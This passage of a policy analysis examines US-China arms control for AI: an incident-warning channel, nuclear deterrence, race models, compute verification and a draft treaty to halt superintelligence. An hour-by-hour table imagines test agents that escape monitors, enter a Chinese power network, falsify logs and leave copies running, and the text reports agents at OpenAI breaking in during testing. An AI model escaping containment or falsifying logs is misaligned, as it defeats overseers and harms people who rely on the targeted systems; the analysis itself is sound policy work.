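The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on harm would spare officials many trivial reports. But engineers who find an intrusion seldom know at first how much damage it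 will do, so a government that waits for proof will send its warning late. Triolo's threshold is therefore better suited to a warning channel. The record of the risk reduction centres also suggests that frequent minor notices do no harm and may keep the line working.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of any incident that involves nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Most other messages would go to technical staff. Triolo would place these staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. As of mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what those people should do after an alert.

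The hardest part is protecting secrets, because a government may have to hand over network addresses, logs and the weakness that the agents exploited to prove that an intrusion was accidental. These details could show a rival how to attack others in the same way, or how capable an unreleased model is. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies to warnings as well as inspections. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect what they receive.

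### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents one summer morning, when Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington. The agents escape and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company.

| Washington time | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Monitors stop the agents before they leave the test environment | The agents find an opening that nobody knew about |
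| 11:00 | The electricity company traces the intruder to American servers and tells Beijing | Beijing assumes that the American government is attacking |
| 13:00 | The developer notices, stops the agents and saves the logs | The agents have falsified the logs |
| 14:00 | The developer reports to an American agency | No law requires it to, and its lawyers want to wait |
| 16:00 | Agency staff decide that the incident meets the threshold | The threshold requires proof of harm |
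| 17:00 | Washington sends the addresses the agents used and the time they stopped | Intelligence officials remove the addresses to protect a source |
| 17:10 | A duty officer in Beijing, where it is 05:10, reads the message and wakes an engineer | Nobody is on duty, or the officer dares not act without orders |
| 19:00 | Chinese engineers confirm that the intrusion stopped at the stated time | Copies that the developer missed are still running |
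| 20:00 | Beijing replies, holds its own hackers back and asks for help with repairs | Leaders decide that the message was a cover story |

Even if every step succeeds, Beijing hears nothing from 11:00 to 17:00. If its officials start at 60 per cent and expect prompt warnings, six hours of silence could push them towards the 93 per cent calculated earlier, and they may already have struck back by then. It would help to send a short first message at 14:00, before the agency has judged the incident, saying that an American company may be responsible and that an investigation has begun. This message would reveal few secrets, but an attacker could easily send the same one, so it could gain a few hours at most before Beijing needed details it could check.

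The reply matters as much as the warning, because if Washington sends details and hears nothing, as it did in 2001, American officials can't tell whether Beijing believes them or is preparing to retaliate. Each new warning would also reassure Chinese officials less. By the third "accident" in a year, they could reasonably conclude that an attacker would send such messages too.

### How much the relationship will bear

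Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and a race that close makes cooperation hard. He still sees some use in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan thinks Trump allows the talks because he is confident of the American lead, much as Bessent said in May. If so, a shrinking lead could weaken American support for the talks just when a misunderstanding might be most dangerous.

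Sisson expects no breakthrough but says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* for making contact routine before an emergency.

McGuire is probably right about the next year or two. A channel does not require either side to slow down, and on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. But the optimists' case that the channel is useful does not depend on warmer relations. Washington and Moscow kept their lines open through the invasions of Afghanistan and Ukraine because each could expect to benefit from further messages.

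It is less clear whether a hotline leads to broader agreements. The partial test ban followed the 1963 hotline within weeks, but both were responses to the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may not have led to the treaty. The American and Chinese presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and it has not led to any arms limits. Their governments would learn more from regular test messages and reports of minor incidents than from another summit statement, because China's past refusals to answer came during crises, when its officials had the least freedom to respond.

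## How AI changes the bargain

A warning channel lets Washington and Beijing explain an accident, but it doesn't limit the AI they build. A limit on frontier AI would depend on the same four conditions as a limit on missiles: mutual vulnerability, timely detection, a slow shift in power and little gain from cheating. AI makes the first three harder to meet. It may make the last one easier, because an unsafe system could harm the state that built it.

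### A large and sudden shift in power

Many researchers expect AI to speed up its own development. AI systems would help to design better ones, which would help to design still better ones, and the same could happen with chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress could fit into a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant designs have to be procured and manufactured before they change anything.

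Rapid AI progress would make the commitment problem severe. Miles Brundage argues in Perry World House's collection that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would leave a rising state almost no time to reassure its rival with concessions.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, therefore sees preventive attack as the path to war most closely tied to an AI race. A trailing state might strike data centres, power supplies or researchers before its rival got further ahead, and a leading state might do the same to protect its lead. But he doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. A strike would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control what American companies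 had built.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to peace than what AI can do. He advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate the military power it will bring. The advice is sensible, but the United States will find it hard to follow, because companies looking for investors have good reason to exaggerate, and they influence opinion more than the government does. The government has also made the advice harder to follow by choosing to call AI in general "super intelligence".

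### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The danger to a trailing state depends largely on whether AI could take away its ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others think it might. Patell and Guest call the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely.

An attacker might use AI to find submarines and truck-mounted missiles, disable the enemy's command network, or shoot down any missiles that survived the attack. James Fearon doubts that any of these would work reliably. He makes this argument in Perry World House's collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

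Finding and destroying the weapons is hard because the attacker must succeed against nearly all of them at once. Suppose a state has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 110 is 0.99^110, or 33 per cent. Even if each chance is 99.9 per cent, there is a one-in-ten risk that at least one survives. The attacker also cannot know these percentages in advance, because it cannot rehearse the attack. The defender can add decoys, which are much cheaper than submarines. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, navies could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

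A cyberattack on the command network could disable every launcher at once. Fearon proposes isolating these networks more thoroughly from outside computers and authenticating orders with random codes printed on paper. He also points out that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered.

Perfect missile defence looks even less likely to him. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and a state can overwhelm a defence with decoys. It can also avoid using missiles by smuggling small bombs into the enemy's territory or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly in response to American missile defences.

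Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are also sceptical. Patell and Guest cite their 2025 work for the point that an attacker must reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several difficult technologies to work together. Edward Geist, whose research Fearon uses, goes further and argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

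The sceptics have the better argument about a planned surprise attack, because a government would have to risk its own cities on an untested system. Their argument is weaker in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike. They also assume that the defender has time to respond. Printing code tables is quick, but building submarines and launchers takes years, and AI might advance faster than that. China has fewer warheads than Russia, so it has less margin for error.

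Fearon concedes that his remedies also have drawbacks. Missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch would be harder for an enemy to disable, but impossible to recall. If a state protected its deterrent by hiding weapons in lakes, on the seabed or in foreign cities, they would be hard to count, so any future cap on warheads would be harder to verify.

If the deterrent survives, however, winning the AI race is worth much less. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Even enormous economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

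AI could still change the outcome of smaller conflicts. Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The commitment problem is therefore more serious for disputed territory than for the survival of the great powers. A cap on AI might be easier to negotiate if governments believed this, but they could continue to fear total defeat even if that fear is mistaken.

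### Nobody can be sure who is ahead

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot measure how capable an AI model is. Rendall and colleagues add that even direct tests of AI systems are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Each side may also have secretly penetrated the other's networks. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it would win.

Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection that this uncertainty is the main danger. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's forces and intentions and went through repeated crises. A long stretch of partly visible progress towards AGI could produce the same mistakes. She would therefore prefer faster development, provided governments and companies could watch each other's progress through published test results, the size of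 computing clusters and energy use.

Kreps also thinks AGI could reduce misunderstandings once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a set of sanctions, and if their systems gave similar forecasts, they would have a common starting point for talks. She admits that shared forecasts could spread the same error to both sides, and that a government that opened its work while its rival stayed secretive might put itself at a disadvantage.

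Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the race itself is the danger. His evidence that companies are cutting corners is that they sometimes held back finished models for many months in 2023, but by 2025 often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other too quickly for anyone to stop the escalation.

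Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous wait. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so governments would gain little by hurrying.

Kreps's proposal also requires both speed and openness, but a race gives each side more reason to keep secrets. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 support Brundage, because the company lost control of systems it was still testing and took days to find out. Kreps is still right that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst, but game theorists have found that openness can make them behave less safely.

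### When haste endangers everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

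Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

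ε·s·e/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. The formulas give the following risks for other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams (μ = 1.5, e = 1) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two less hostile teams (μ = 1.5, e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
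| Two hostile teams, skill matters more (μ = 3, e = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five hostile teams (μ = 1.5, e = 1) | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, and so knows it needs to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and s the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, the second team must reduce its own safety to s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value to the second team of letting the leader win, where e is the fraction of the prize's value it loses when the leader wins instead. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below Δ/e.

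With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can keep its safety at 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead has to reduce its safety to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 per cent.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) use a related model of states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. States again choose between safety and performance, and a disaster affects every state, but the better performer does not always win. A race is more decisive when a small lead in performance raises the probability of victory by more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

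In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, information about rivals can lower the risk as well as raise it, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race and take more risks when they learn they are close. On balance, they find public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The table is consistent with this exception, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins and two hostile teams do slightly worse when everything is public.

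Governments cannot choose to know nothing about their own AI programmes, so in practice they can only choose whether to keep capabilities private or make them public. Kreps's case for openness is strongest when rivals are not very hostile and a narrow lead does not settle the contest, and weakest when both sides think a few months' advantage will decide everything. Reducing enmity lowers the risk whether capabilities are private or public. One way to reduce it is to persuade each side that it could live with the other's success, which a secure nuclear deterrent would help to do.

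Both models greatly simplify by assuming that teams know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are and that nobody can catch up after losing. Real developers may underestimate the danger, which would make a race riskier than the models imply, but they may also be able to catch up, which would make it less risky.

In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Such a game cannot reproduce the institutions that advise a president, but the result is consistent with the fear that the trailing side will take the larger risks. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has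 caught up before using a risky technology.

The shared danger could also make agreement easier. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute racing advocates' usual description of AI as a prisoners' dilemma. They argue that racing increases several serious risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that one country's racing encourages the other to race.

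Suppose the payoffs in the earlier arms race example are quantities, and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. Racing alone brings 4, mutual restraint 3, a race by both 2, and restraint against a racing rival 1. Now let a lone racer cause a disaster 30 per cent of the time and two racers 40 per cent. The expected payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3.0 | 0.7 |
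| Race | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A state now does better to hold back if its rival does, so neither gains by cheating on a mutual pause. But a state still does better to race if its rival races, so each has to be confident that the other will hold back. This is closer to a coordination problem than to a prisoners' dilemma.

But the result depends on both governments believing in the danger. If one of them thinks that racing alone carries only a 20 per cent risk, its expected payoff from cheating rises to 3.2 and cheating becomes tempting again. Research that persuaded both governments of the same risk estimate might do as much for an agreement as better inspection. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would make mutual restraint easier if American policy did not change China's mind.

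### Private firms and fast followers

Private companies build the leading AI models and set their own schedules, but a rival may not distinguish these companies from their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's work on the game of Go as part of American state power. The Pentagon has made that view more plausible by signing contracts worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

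A pact between two states also loses its value if others can soon build what it restricts. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average. These averages cover different groups of models, and test scores may not measure everything that matters in a war, so they are only rough guides to the gap at the end of 2026.

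Suppose the United States and China froze their AI models at today's level, and a developer outside the agreement was seven months behind. The developer would catch up in seven months if it kept advancing at the same speed. If it had relied on the two countries' published work and now advanced at half that speed, it would need 14 months. Either way, the two countries would have to bring the developer into the agreement or abandon the freeze.

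A pact could last longer than the figures for open models suggest, because Chinese companies release many of the best open models. If Beijing enforced the agreement at home, it would stop many of the companies that quickly catch up with the leaders, as well as its own leading developers. But nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Theft could also spread the technology. Brundage reports that RAND, an American research institute, found that leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers.

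Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China by barring or limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the rules several times. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in November 2026 the United States tightened the restrictions again.

The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The shortage matters even when a good model is free to download, because a country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies.

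But the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier. These companies have trained models more efficiently, bought smuggled chips and rented computers in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to use chips they could not buy at home. The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips, which could make the controls less effective in future. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Perry World House's collection, think the controls are not enough to hold back the spread of AI and expect the great powers to reach major milestones at nearly the same time.

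A small gap helps the bargain in one way, because a leader that is only months ahead has less opportunity to dominate. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostile teams take the greatest risks when the gap is small. Chip controls might make a race safer by widening the gap, but they might also convince Beijing that Washington intends to keep China behind permanently.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware, digital marks or safety procedures, rather than limit AI in general. Governments could then see more of what each other's forces were using without inspecting the whole civilian economy. Companies might join to win government contracts, gain access to state resources and avoid losing important markets.

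The cartel addresses the problem, identified in Vaynman and Volpe's earlier study, that outsiders cannot distinguish military AI from civilian AI. It also fits a market with only a few leading developers. But a state planning to cheat would leave the mark off, and members would have to be able to detect unmarked military systems, which again requires telling military AI from civilian AI. The cartel would therefore work better for weapons with visible hardware than for a model that helps plan a cyberattack.

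### Proving that a lead will not be abused

A country that pulled far ahead in AI could try to prevent an attack by proving that it would not use its lead to destroy its rivals' independence. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They argue that governments should compare this policy with the alternatives, but do not claim that it is the best one.

A promise of this kind is hard to believe because AI might make the United States so powerful that today's penalties would no longer deter it, and because a peaceful government might become more aggressive, or lose an election, once domination was possible. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would deter abuse or make it impossible.

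| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Breaking it would damage America's reputation | A dominant country may not need a good reputation, and its voters may not object |
| Rules written into AI models | Models would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can often get round refusals, and anyone who holds the model can cheaply retrain it |
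| Limits built into chips | AI systems would lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take several years, and ordinary research could still lead to new weapons |
| More power for Congress | The president would have to consult it before striking first | A short attack by machines might fall outside the legal definition of a conflict |
| Escrow | The United States would lose valuable assets held by a third party | It might recover them by force |
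| Active shields | Weapons could fire only after an enemy attack | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike would disable key American systems | A false alarm could cripple the country, and new systems might lack the trigger |

Some familiar ways of showing good intentions would not work. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 10. If it gives up 3 in advance to appear peaceful, it ends up with 7 by dominating and −3 by holding back, so it still prefers to dominate. A penalty of 3 for breaking its promise is also too small, because the government gets 7 by dominating and 0 by holding back. A penalty of 12 would change those outcomes to −2 and 0, so it would keep its promise.

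Escrow could provide a large penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. To prevent this, an aggressive United States would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. But nobody knows how large the penalty would need to be, because AI could greatly increase the value of domination.

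The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Any participant could restore United Nations sanctions by reporting a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty needed the great powers to enforce it. A machine that switched off American data centres would work without their consent, which is why an American president is unlikely to install one.

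Some measures could alarm the rival they were meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced new safeguards for secret weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close. China would also find it difficult to reciprocate. It has no independent legislature that could restrain its leader, so several of the institutional measures would mean little there.

Restraint is more practical when the rival is uncertain. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to dominate China. The combined risk of domination is 10 per cent. If China would lose 100 from domination and 20 from a preventive war, its expected loss from waiting is only 10, so it waits. If it became sure that AI could be decisive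 and that the United States would get it first, its expected loss from waiting would rise to 40 and it would attack. American measures that reduced the chance of Washington using AI this way from 40 to 15 per cent would then be enough to keep the peace, though they would be far from a guarantee.

The modest measures are therefore more useful before anyone has a clear lead. Regular talks, public rules for government AI and a stronger role for Congress could each slightly lower Beijing's estimate of the danger. They would need frequent renewal, because an assurance from one administration is weak evidence of what the next will do.

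The leader could also share some of its gains. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. The deal can enforce itself, since each side loses the benefit if it cheats. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither very small nor very large, because a close follower may prefer to try to win and a distant one may have too little to offer. The exchange resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology. It would require the United States to share part of the advantage that its chip controls are meant to protect.

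## Proposals for verified limits on AI

Even if the United States promised not to abuse its lead, both countries could keep building more powerful AI. Most proposals to limit this development would measure compute, because outsiders can see and count chips more easily than any other input to a frontier model.

Chips are easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has countless other uses, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. TSMC needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. China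 is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to watch factories there too.

The chips also fill large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Engineers often measure a cluster, or set of linked chips, by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would do the same work. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

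Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

### What an inspector would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how inspections might work. The RAND working paper, which has not yet had formal peer review, covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Each party would declare its chips and how it used them, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete.

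| What the inspector checks | How a party could hide a violation | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks: the register lists every chip | Leave old chips off the register, or divert new ones | Factory and sales records, counts at each site |
| Data centres: no large site is missing | Conceal a site, or spread its chips over many small ones | Satellite images, power use, informants |
| Training runs: the chips did the declared work and nothing else | File a false account, or run a secret project on part of a declared cluster | Repeating samples of the work, measuring power use and traffic between chips |
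| Later use: models in service meet the agreed rules | Show inspectors one model and run another | Confirming which model produced a given output, then testing that model |

A government that wanted to cheat would have to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false training record but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would hide a data centre rather than falsify a record.

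Baker and colleagues want several independent methods for every check. They describe six: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If each method had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

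Governments could fairly soon start using the three methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could evade the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors at the data centres or switching the chips off.

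Inspectors would also see some of each country's most valuable secrets. A thief could use a stolen model immediately, so the trade-off between transparency and security is at least as severe as it was for missile factories. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors test the model inside a sealed computer that both sides have examined, which would release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic. Such testing might ease the trade-off considerably, but Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break the current versions, and China might not trust a security feature designed by an American company.

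A suspicious finding would not show whether a government or a company was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that promptly reported a violation would probably not be responsible for it, whereas a government that stayed silent would look complicit. The United States and China could use their incident channel for such reports, although neither government has proposed this.

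### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a complete draft treaty. They think companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction could follow. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's models.

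Its main limits count the arithmetical operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve, and only with listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Using more than 10^23 operations to retrain a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |
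| Running a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared and monitored buildings |
| Research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or improve AI chips | Restricted or forbidden |

The upper limit is below what developers already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about three times as many operations as the limit allows.

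The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in 12 days. Since Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find a cluster of that size, the draft depends heavily on sales records, domestic police and informants.

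An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections. Both countries would also use their own spies and satellites. Members would have 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored buildings. The director of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

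Member states would enforce the agreement themselves. They would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it and impose sanctions on violators. If that failed, they could take stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project.

The draft makes several demanding assumptions. American and Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Scher and colleagues accept that these leaders did not believe this in mid-2025. The two countries would also have to bring in or restrain everyone else, because Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China paused, another developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. Frontier AI would also have to keep needing large numbers of chips.

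The models already in use would also have to be too weak to do much of the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true in August 2025, but models have improved a lot since then, so the assumption is now less likely to hold. The assumption matters because inspectors can detect new training more easily than they can tell what people ask existing models to do.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

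The detection-lag condition treats the time available to catch a cheat as fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this time would shrink every month during a pause in AI development.

In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the original gap because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

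Both countries could also pause but keep adding chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models would stay the same, but a follower that started cheating later would have more chips to use. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

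Let C be a country's payoff if both keep to the pause, B its payoff if it breaks out undetected, and R its payoff if both race. If monitors would make m discoveries a month on average, the chance that they catch a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A caught cheat gets R, because its rival starts racing too. Keeping to the pause therefore pays if:

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))·R + e^(−mw)·B

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that will deter cheating:

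m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w

If w halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring. But neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is C − R. If each unit of monitoring costs a country c, an agreement is possible only while:

w ≥ c·ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/(C − R)

Gan sets C at 2.5, B at 3.2, R at 1 and c at 27, so w has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and at least one country would then no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring.

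| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research, and monitors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

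The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's basic figures, support for such a pause would run out within two years.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring might reveal.

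Gan's agreement also offers only limited protection. At the start, the least monitoring that deters cheating would catch only 32 per cent of attempts in time. In theory that is enough, because a country caught cheating would lose a lot. A government that feared an irrational or overconfident rival would want to catch more, but even the most monitoring either country would pay for would miss about half of all attempts.

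The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing, cheating gets faster. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, so negotiators would need to limit the number of chips as well as their use. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the council cap yearly chip production but does not require a cap.

### When a state leaves

Few proposals explain how the limits would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compared earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out how members would know the treaty had achieved its purpose. Most only include terms for a dissatisfied member to leave.

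A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last years before it preparing to race. A rule that lifted the limits after a period without AI accidents would tempt opponents of AI to cause some. Such a period would also reveal little about what might happen without the limits. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgment.

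Finke recommends a five-year agreement that would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because such clauses caused bitter disputes when the United States left the ABM Treaty and North Korea left the NPT. The Washington Naval Treaty of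 1922 allowed no exit before the end of 1936 and required two years' notice. It lasted until then, although some parties broke its rules.

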